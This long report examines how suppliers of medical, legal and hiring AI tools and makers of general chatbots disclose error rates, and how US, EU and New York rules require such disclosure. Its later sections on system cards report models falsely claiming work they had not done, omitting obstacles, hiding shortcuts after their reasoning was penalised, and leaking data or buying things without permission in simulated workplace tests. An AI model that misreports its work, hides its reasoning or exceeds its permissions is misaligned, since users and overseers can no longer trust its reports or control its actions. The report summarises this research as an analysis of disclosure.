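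The notice states how errors were counted because *One note in three* found errors in anywhere from 28% to 97% of the same notes, depending on the instructions. It uses a fairly inclusive standard, since doctors want to know how much they will have to correct. It reports an error rate instead of an accuracy rate, which takes no extra work and may make readers more careful. The interval discourages doctors from treating a later rate of 16% or 20% as a real change. The separate figure for serious errors shows that most corrections are minor.

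Each draft appears once in the failure counts, under its most serious error, so the counts add up to 72. Wrong drugs come first because they can do harm quickly, even though missing symptoms are more common. Three failures are few enough to remember. The line about other errors is there so that doctors don't assume the rest of the note is safe.

Each typical failure has a matching check, because knowing about a weakness helps little if the reader can't correct it. The check for missing symptoms is the weakest of the three, since it relies on memory. The supplier could improve it by adding a button that plays the last two minutes of the recording.

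The notice separates groups that nobody tested from a group with too few patients to judge. The 29% rate for patients with non-native accents could be due to chance, but leaving it out would hide a possible disparity. Details of the training data and the full results by group belong in the buyer's card.

### Will users ignore the notice?

Many users will probably ignore a warning, especially if it never changes. Training may not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately flawed ChatGPT suggestions still reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound ones. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

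One alternative is to make users decide before they see the AI's answer. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who did this performed about as well with misleading advice as a group without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse. But deciding first didn't protect doctors in an experiment reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). When the AI was wrong about every heart recording, doctors who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others.

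A supplier can test its notice by showing it to a random half of doctors and comparing the share of errors each group corrects. It would need about 160 errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 30% to 45%. At the sample scribe's error rate, that is roughly 900 drafts per group, and somewhat more if some doctors are much more careful than others. If the notice makes no difference, the supplier could build the check into the product, for example by making doctors confirm each new drug before signing.

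### Will the rates go out of date?

An outdated accuracy rate can be worse than none if it reassures people. Schlicker and colleagues told 48 physicians and final-year medical students that an AI for classifying heart sounds was 96% accurate. Over four blocks of ten recordings, they lowered its real accuracy from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. Some also classified the recordings before seeing the AI's advice, and their unaided accuracy did not fall. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked about changes.

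The researchers suspect that the 96% figure made participants doubt themselves instead of the AI. But every participant saw that figure, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the advice. Real tools also rarely fail so completely or so fast.

An expiry date on a notice limits how long an old rate stays on screen, and the supplier or hospital can withdraw the notice early if monthly checks show a change. Leaving rates out wouldn't help users spot a decline in the tool's performance. The tool's typical failures may stay the same for longer than its rate, but an update can change them too, so a new version needs a new test.

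### Does candour penalise honest suppliers?

A supplier that publishes an 18% error rate may lose customers to one that only calls its product "highly accurate". In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who thinks dropping disclaimers makes people less worried and increases use. Ibrahim and colleagues' more explicit labels made people slightly less likely to want to use the chatbot again.

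Describing specific failures may put users off less. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiments, people who saw where the AI failed didn't rate it significantly less helpful or trustworthy, and were about as willing to use it again. The groups were small, and the participants weren't choosing between rival products. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads. But a card can be flattering, so this doesn't show how publishing bad results affects a supplier.

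A supplier is probably penalized when it is the only one to disclose its errors. Buyers can reduce this penalty by requiring the same notice from every bidder and treating a missing error rate as unknown, not as zero. They should also have the same people count errors in every product's drafts, so that the rates are comparable.

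## What must suppliers disclose, and what do they disclose?

A regulator can spare honest suppliers this penalty by requiring all suppliers to disclose the same things. The United States began requiring this for the predictive tools in health record software in January 2025. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026, and people on each side of the dispute over it made most of the arguments for and against compulsory disclosure.

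### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health record software such as Epic's. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. In a letter opposing the change, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites ONC figures showing that nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals and about three quarters of office-based doctors use certified software.

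A rule called HTI-1, which ONC finalised in January 2024, added a condition for tools such as sepsis alerts and readmission scores. From 1 January 2025, certified software had to show users 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool that came with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes what they covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it was for
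- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the supplier validated it and how well it performed
- how the supplier would maintain and monitor it

Suppliers also had to manage the risks of these tools and keep the information up to date. The rule set no minimum accuracy, so a supplier could sell a poor sepsis alert as long as it disclosed the results.

### The regulator's reasons for removing them

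In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the source attributes as part of a package called HTI-5. The package would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 and revises seven, but it still drops the source attributes and the risk management duty. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from its audit office, says the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three of its instructions, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The old duties remain in force until 28 December.

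The proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2025), gave four main reasons:

- Suppliers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at it.
- The expected benefits had not appeared. ONC had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from hospitals choosing better sepsis models.
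- The rule covered suppliers of certified record software but not other technology companies selling similar tools.
- Suppliers said that the work was a burden and held back innovation.

ONC also cited a January 2025 presidential order requiring a review of AI rules made under an earlier, since-revoked order. It acknowledged that it had first proposed the source attributes more than six months before the earlier order was issued.

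ONC's reasons for the final rule were similar. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, says ONC had not seen benefits that justified the cost. Nonalgorithmic adds that ONC considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The health department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Because this estimate covers the whole rule, including changes to testing and to criteria unrelated to AI, it does not measure the cost of the source attributes.

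### Did anyone use the information?

Neither side has good evidence. ONC's statement about clinicians rests on an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to comply. The requirement was less than four months old at the time. Any record of people opening the information would be in suppliers' and hospitals' own logs, so the lack of public evidence doesn't show that nobody opened it.

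One fact from the sepsis studies gives ONC's doubts some support. In August 2025, eight months after the requirement began, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis alert, although the second version ranked patients much better. Disclosure had not led them to switch quickly. But switching requires local training and testing, so they may have known about the difference and not yet acted on it.

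The evidence for demand is also indirect. The California Department of Justice cites a March 2025 survey by CHAI, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The respondents were all members of an organisation that promotes model cards, and they could call transparency important without having to do anything about it. The letter also mentions 36 health systems where CHAI had introduced its cards, which is somewhat stronger evidence because using a card takes effort.

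ONC could have settled the question by asking a sample of suppliers how often customers opened the information, and asking hospital purchasing committees whether it had ever changed a decision. The second question matters more because a committee might open a card only once and still use it to reject a dangerous tool.

### The objections to removal

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the source attributes. Some argued that ONC had focused on clinicians, few of whom study a model's training data during a shift, and overlooked the teams that buy AI tools and oversee their safety. Those teams can use the information before a tool goes live, and later check the supplier's claims against the tool's performance.

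The California Department of Justice began asking hospitals about commercial decision tools in August 2022. Many said they relied on the supplier's assurance that a tool was unbiased. They generally had little insight into how the tools worked, and reported that suppliers often treated important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from their data but reported no check on whether this reduced bias. The letter gives no counts, so it is hard to tell how common each problem was.

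California also answers ONC's other reasons. It says ONC could improve the cards if doctors find them hard to use. It also rejects the idea that ONC should ask less of certified software because other companies are exempt, since so many hospitals buy certified products that ONC's standards influence the whole market. Extending the rule to the exempt companies might have been fairer, but ONC had said its legal powers limited how far it could treat similar products alike.

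Removing the disclosure requirement will also make it harder for hospitals to comply with the federal rule against discrimination, which requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input. Suppliers know the inputs, but after 28 December ONC will no longer require them to disclose this information.

The EHR Association (2026) welcomed several parts of the final rule but did not mention the source attributes. It was also pleased that ONC dropped some proposals the association had raised concerns about.

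ONC had also proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that health care providers feared they would have to check for the features themselves and that suppliers might remove the features to save money. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to negotiate contracts.

The same argument applies to AI tools, perhaps more strongly. A small hospital can't easily make Epic disclose its validation results, and it often has too few patients with sepsis to run its own test of the alert. Gayed defends the distinction by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security, whereas how a supplier explains its AI is a design choice. But buyers can't easily verify a tool's reported sensitivity either.

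Hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes in their contracts, and ask again after each update. They can adapt DIHI's "Model Facts" label instead of designing their own form. DIHI updated the label to match those attributes, and its licence lets anyone adapt it, even commercially.

### Devices, high-risk tools and hiring

Three other sets of rules apply to specialised tools, and each has large gaps.

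| Rules | What the supplier or user must measure | Who sees it | Examples of what escapes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US source attributes | Validation and performance, by measures the supplier chooses | Users of certified record software | Tools from companies that don't sell certified software | End on 28 December |
| FDA device rules | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use | The FDA, with a short public summary | Much decision support, most AI scribes | In force |
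| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Accuracy, and results for particular groups where appropriate | Organisations that use the tool | Legal research tools for law firms | Postponed |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Selection rates and impact ratios by sex and ethnicity | The public | Tools that play a minor part in the decision | In force |

The FDA reviews a medical device before it goes on sale, but it has no standard list of accuracy measures for AI. Suppliers bring most AI devices to market by showing that the device is about as safe and effective as an existing one. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA suggested adding a model card to the public summary.

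Many tools don't undergo this review. US law exempts decision support software that meets several conditions, including that the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation and that the software doesn't analyse medical images. Software generally had to offer a list of options to stay outside the device rules until January 2026, when the FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption. The FDA no longer intends to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

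Administrative software is exempt too, though it can treat groups unequally. The California Department of Justice describes a tool at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so staff could double-book those slots. The tool led to more double-booking for poor and marginalised patients. For tools like this, and for many decision support tools inside the patient record, the rule against discrimination is now the main federal protection.

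The FDA has published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and is still considering how to regulate them. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, covers the reply from a telehealth trade group, which wants manufacturers to be accountable for their products. The group also supports plans that let the FDA approve certain future changes in advance. Such plans would suit tools that change often, provided each new version gets its own error rate.

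The EU AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" tools, which include those used in hiring, policing and many medical devices. Article 15 requires these tools to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and suppliers must state that level and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, the tool's performance for particular groups of people. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or prescribes a measure, so two suppliers of similar tools could report figures that a buyer can't compare.

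These duties were to begin in August 2026 for tools such as hiring software, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Whether the rules apply also depends on who uses the tool. A legal research tool that helps a judge interpret the law is generally high-risk, but the same tool in a law firm is not, even though its errors appear in lawyers' court filings.

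New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is much more specific. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have had it independently audited within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The audit compares selection rates by sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two. Every audit uses the same formula, so the results are easier to compare than those under the other rules.

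But the law does not require any test of whether the tool chose the right people, and it leaves out age and disability. It applies only if the tool's output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrides human judgement. An employer can avoid the audit by deciding that its recruiters give the score less weight than that.

### What the public summaries contain

By the end of 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI devices, 295 of them in that year. Fewer than 2% had support from randomised trials, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Many diagnostic tools don't need a randomised trial to show that they detect a disease, but they need a published accuracy figure, which is often missing.

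A 2025 review in npj Digital Medicine scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 kinds of information, such as training data and accuracy. The average score was 3.3. More than half of the summaries gave no performance measure, and nearly half reported no clinical study. Another 2025 review, by Lin and colleagues in JAMA Health Forum, covered 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. The study design was missing for 47% of them and demographic information for 96%.

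These reviews covered only public information. Suppliers may have given the FDA more, so a missing figure doesn't mean that nobody measured it. But a hospital choosing between two products is in much the same position as if nobody had. The scientific literature doesn't supply the missing figures either, since few of the radiology studies that Walston and colleagues reviewed gave full results by group.

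Research standards call for more disclosure. TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for medical studies of language models, calls for authors to report the kinds of errors they found when comparing outputs with a reference standard. CHART, which covers studies of chatbots that give health advice, calls for them to define the reference standard and describe how the chatbot's answers differed from it. Both apply to journal papers, so a supplier that publishes results on its own website does not have to follow them.

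### Compliance in New York

In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to job applicants from 13. The remaining employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may not have used a hiring tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, which makes the law hard to enforce.

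The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline did not reach the right department.

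Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well because applicants who don't get an interview rarely know that software scored them and can't see how it scored anyone else.

### What suppliers say about their own errors

No comparable rule covers legal research tools in the United States, and their suppliers disclose little. Thomson Reuters published a figure of about 90% accuracy without the questions or marking rules behind it, and neither it nor LexisNexis took part in the Vals comparison.

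Clinical suppliers' disclosures are not consistently better. Epic's figures for its first sepsis alert depended on billing codes. OpenEvidence has no public version number, so nobody can match a published result to the product in use today. Aidoc's completed CHAI card is more encouraging.

A published figure can also be too good to believe. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company whose software summarises patients' records, advertised a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 it settled with the Texas Attorney General, who alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing. By the 3 ÷ n rule, supporting that claimed rate would take about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe error. At five minutes each, a doctor would need 25,000 hours to check them.

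Some figures become public only through legal action. In six states, Medicare is piloting AI that screens treatment requests. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI suppliers in the pilot's first three months without announcing it.

In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the share to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). This may not be an error rate, because the AI may pass doubtful requests to a person. But the figure is still useful when the suppliers earn part of their pay from savings on denied requests.

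### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory disclosure is that small hospitals often can't get the information any other way, while large ones can negotiate for it or run their own tests. Voluntary disclosure also rewards suppliers that publish only flattering results. Buyers don't always make up for this. Ontario, for example, gave accuracy 4% of the points when it chose AI scribes.

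Cost is a reasonable objection, especially for a small company that would have to test every version of its product on many groups of patients. But the burden depends on what the rule requires. Preparing and updating 31 attributes for every predictive tool is far more work than publishing one page of error counts, and a careful supplier should do most of the testing behind those counts anyway.

Suppliers also worry about trade secrets, which are a better reason for withholding some things than others. Details of training data or of how a model works could help a competitor. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a scribe from the number of drug errors in 400 notes, though it could well use that number to win sales. A rule could therefore require suppliers to disclose results and known failures but let them keep training data confidential.

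The hardest objection to answer is that suppliers' error rates may not be comparable. The same notes can have very different error rates under strict and lenient counting instructions. If a law required only "the error rate", suppliers would have an incentive to choose the most lenient count, and the most honest supplier could look the worst. New York avoids this problem by prescribing a formula, but that formula uses selection rates, which don't require anyone to judge what counts as an error. A regulator that wanted comparable error rates for scribes would have to give every supplier the same recordings, have independent people mark the notes, and replace the recordings regularly so that nobody could tune a product to them.

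A cheaper first step could be to apply one term of the Texas settlement to every supplier. If Pieces advertises a figure for its AI's accuracy, it must also disclose what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check the claim. Extending this rule would cost little and expose no trade secrets, and it would have made Thomson Reuters explain its 90% figure. The rule wouldn't cover suppliers that publish no figures, so buyers would still have to ask them.

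## How do general chat systems report their errors by comparison?

The companies that make general chat systems publish far more test results than most sellers of specialised tools. OpenAI and Anthropic release a long report, called a system card, on how they tested each major model and what they found. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 has 319 pages, according to Digital Applied (2026). Google publishes shorter model cards, and added a separate safety report for Gemini 4 Argon.

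Much of this material concerns misuse and models that act against instructions. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the headings for the first 90 pages cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, but not factual accuracy, medical advice or law. Someone who wants to know how often a chatbot gets a drug dose or a filing deadline wrong has to search these documents for the few parts that cover something similar.

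### Factual errors

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test built from past ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. OpenAI counted how often GPT-6 Astra made any error in these conversations, and how often it repeated the reported one. It made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI warns that the rates are much higher than in ordinary use because it chose conversations prone to errors.

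Using conversations in which earlier models failed also favours the new model, because they are unlikely to reveal a kind of error that only the new model makes. The conversations include only errors that somebody noticed, so they probably leave out many invented details in fields the user didn't know well.

An earlier card gave figures closer to an ordinary error rate. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.2 in December 2025 using thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and an AI grader with web access. About 0.8% of claims were wrong, and 5.8% of answers contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher partly because each answer contains many claims. If each of ten claims has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 7.7%.

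The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card contains only the test on reported errors, so on this point the newer card is less useful to an ordinary user than the older one.

Google's cards for its smaller models can be harder to follow. For more on known limitations, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers readers to *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, which refers them to *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which refers them to the card for version 3.5. The 3.6 card warns of "general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations". These limitations apply to every language model, so the warning doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

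### Health and legal questions

OpenAI reports more on health than on any other professional field in the GPT-6 Astra card's safety sections. It uses four versions of HealthBench, including one built around clinicians' questions. The scores run up to 100:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra, adjusted for length | GPT-6 Astra, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| HealthBench | 58.3 | 56.9 |
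| HealthBench Hard | 36.6 | 34.2 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 | 95.4 |

The adjustment is there because a long answer has more chances to meet the marking criteria. For the Professional version, the formula is:

adjusted score = unadjusted score − 1.47 × (average length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by 3.5 points. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, which lowered its score by 5.4 points. OpenAI publishes the formula, the answer lengths and both sets of scores, which is more than most sellers of specialised tools disclose about their scoring.

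These scores, like the accuracy scores in the Vals study, are shares of the available points, not error rates. The card doesn't include the number of answers that could have harmed a patient, and its health table has no breakdown by medical specialty or type of patient. One model's scores range from 37 to 96 depending on the version of the test, so an advertisement that quoted only one version could make the model look weak or nearly perfect.

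Scores from different teams may not match either. In the NYU study, GPT-5.2 scored 88 on 500 HealthBench tasks, about 30 points higher than OpenAI reports for its much newer model on the standard version of the benchmark. The two teams probably chose different tasks or graded the answers differently.

The same card offers much less on law. Its first nine sections, which include health, hallucinations and alignment, have no heading on legal questions. Legal results appear in product announcements instead. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) mentions a benchmark of legal assignments among the results OpenAI presented in November. For the September launch, OpenAI quoted a researcher at Harvey, a legal AI company, who praised the model for pointing out unsupported assumptions. Neither the benchmark nor the testimonial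 shows how often the chatbot relies on a repealed rule when answering a tenant.

### Political and social bias

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers bias more directly. Its summary describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5. Results on election integrity were slightly lower, but within the margin of error. The summary does not give the rates behind these comparisons.

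In November 2025, Anthropic described its test of political even-handedness, which resembles the paired tests used for medical advice. Testers ask a model for the same kind of help for opposing sides, such as arguments for a Democratic and a Republican health policy, and an AI grader judges whether the two answers are equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly in 94% of pairs and GPT-5 in 89%.

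A month earlier, OpenAI had estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any political bias. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result for GPT-5, because OpenAI's figure is a share of all answers, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, while Anthropic asked only about politics. The two companies also defined bias differently.

Anthropic has used a public test called BBQ to measure social bias in several earlier cards. Some questions describe two people, such as an old man and a young one, and ask which of them is forgetful without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is that nobody can know. A model could answer all such questions correctly and still recommend more scans for rich patients than for poor ones, because the test includes no requests for advice.

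### Honesty about failed work

A system that can't complete a task should tell the user. In the Vals study, ChatGPT often answered from general knowledge when it could not find a legal source, and users need to know when that happens.

In one of OpenAI's tests, models get a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool is broken. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final answer ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a second test, GPT-5.6 Sol made four times as many false reports about its coding work as GPT-6 Astra, such as claiming to have checked something it hadn't. The text of OpenAI's system card gives both results only as ratios, and the rates are in the charts.

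Both models in OpenAI's latest release were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to the November card findings listed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement gives a missing file as an example and says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding product, substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI disclosed the problem at launch, whereas buyers of specialised tools often learn of a new weakness from users.

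Anthropic runs a similar test. Digital Applied reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries in 4.6% of cases in a coding test, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second figure is so high that the test was probably designed to provoke dishonest summaries, and neither figure should be taken as the rate in ordinary work.

Fewer admitted failures can also mean less honesty. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Most users never read this reasoning, but the result is a good reason for testers to check the work itself instead of counting admissions.

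### What a card leaves out for someone with a medical or legal question

Many of the tests leave out parts of the product that surround the model. For example, OpenAI ran the two honesty tests above without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent this kind of deception. Users of those products may therefore see fewer false reports than the tests found.

Such instructions can matter a great deal, as OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces show. Models in these tests could do damage by sending out private data or buying something without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bad outcome in 18.8% of tests without the product's default rules on when to ask the user first, and in 8.0% with them. For GPT-6 Astra, the same rules made little difference (3.4% without them and 3.0% with them). The rates without the rules were therefore not enough to predict the rates with them.

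A model's name may not identify its version either. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, the July version remained in use in two products under the same name. OpenAI's update card distinguishes the versions by month. According to the card, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use that one. The results may not hold at slower, more thorough settings.

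Anthropic sells one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. The safeguards could affect some biomedical answers, so a biomedical result for Mythos may not apply to Fable.

Pooling many fields into one error rate is probably the biggest problem. Suppose 5% of the prompts behind GPT-5.2's figure were about health, and 20% of those answers contained a major error. If the rate for everything else was about 5%, the overall rate would still be 5.8%. Without separate results for health, nobody outside the company can tell whether those answers were that bad or better than average.

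### Outside measures of disclosure

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in the middle. Developers disclosed the least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

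The fall in the average overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure, because the researchers had added new indicators and companies. The index measures only whether a company publishes something. A developer could, and should, earn a point for reporting a high error rate, so a buyer can't treat the score as a measure of quality.

O'Donnell's article on disappearing medical warnings describes a 2025 study, led by Sonali Sharma at Stanford, that tested 15 models released since 2022 on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of answers to health questions that included a disclaimer fell from more than 26% in 2022 to less than 1% in 2025. For images, the share fell from nearly 20% to just over 1%.

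An answer counted as including a disclaimer only if it acknowledged that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice. Advising the user to see a doctor was not enough, so the newer answers were not necessarily less cautious. General disclaimers also have a weak record of changing people's decisions. The decline may therefore matter less for safety than it first appears, but it makes users less likely to see any warning when one would be relevant.

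### Small print and official documents

ChatGPT's warnings about errors are mostly general. A line under the chat box tells users that it can make mistakes, and OpenAI's terms of use tell them not to treat its output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have also barred people from using its products to provide tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. These rules help establish who is responsible when something goes wrong, but they don't describe the mistakes a patient or a tenant should expect.

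Google Cloud's documentation is a little more specific, warning that Gemini models can be overconfident or misinterpret the context in rare situations that their training data didn't cover well. But a patient with an unusual combination of symptoms can't know what was in the training data.

European law requires more documentation, though little of it reaches users. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, the maker of a general-purpose model has duties to three audiences:

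| Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation, including how the maker trained and tested the model |
| Companies that build the model into their own products | Enough information to understand what it can and can't do |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training |

Makers of some free, open models are exempt from the first two duties, but a company that builds a scribe on a closed model such as Gemini must receive a description of the model's limits. Article 53 doesn't require anyone to pass that description on to the doctor who uses the scribe. The public summary covers training data, which is of little help in judging an answer.

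### Health modes and specialised models

Some products fall between domain-specific tools and general chat systems. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI says it is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. The health section of the GPT-6 Astra card gives results for the model but not for ChatGPT Health, although access to a patient's records could prevent some errors and introduce new ones.

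Researchers at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health itself soon after its launch, using written cases. It recommended less urgent care than doctors did in 52% of the cases the doctors had classed as emergencies. Written cases are not a sample of what users ask, so this is not an error rate for ordinary use. Still, someone with chest pain would need this kind of result, and a HealthBench score can't provide it.

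OpenAI reports differently on a model it built for one field. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, has separate sections on medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research. A company that builds general models can evidently break down its results by field when its customers work in that field. OpenAI could do the same for the most common kinds of medical and legal questions that people ask ChatGPT.

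### Which side discloses more?

Developers of general chat systems are clearly better at dating their results than makers of domain-specific tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 opens with corrections made two days after publication, and OpenAI's list of changes to the GPT-6 Astra card includes corrected HealthBench scores. But Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite promising to disclose its models' capabilities and limits. Google later published the card, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists it.

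General chat systems' lead in outside testing is of limited use here. Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research examined GPT-6 Astra's alignment for OpenAI, but that work doesn't measure the accuracy of medical or legal answers. Independent researchers have done more to measure that accuracy, which is easier because anyone can open an account.

| | Specialised tools | General chat systems | Who discloses more |
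|---|---|---|---|
| Published error rates | Often missing, even from regulators' public summaries. Some suppliers advertise figures without the method. | Many test scores, usually with some account of the method, but few rates for ordinary use | Chat systems, though most of their figures aren't error rates |
| Results by field | Any published figure usually concerns the field where people use the tool | Health scores from OpenAI, much less on law | Specialised tools, where they publish anything |
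| Results by group | Rare for medical devices. New York requires selection rates for some hiring tools. | General bias tests, but no breakdown by patient group in OpenAI's health results | Hiring tools covered by the New York law. Otherwise neither. |
| Version dating | Varies: Epic numbers its sepsis models, OpenEvidence has no public version number | Dated cards and lists of corrections, with occasional gaps | Chat systems |
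| Outside testing | Suppliers can refuse access or withdraw from a comparison | Easy for outsiders to test. Experts invited by the makers look mainly at misuse and alignment. | Chat systems |
| Visibility to users | Certified US record software must show details of its predictive tools until 28 December 2026. Most other users see little. | A general warning on screen, with the results in long documents elsewhere | Certified record software until that date, then neither |
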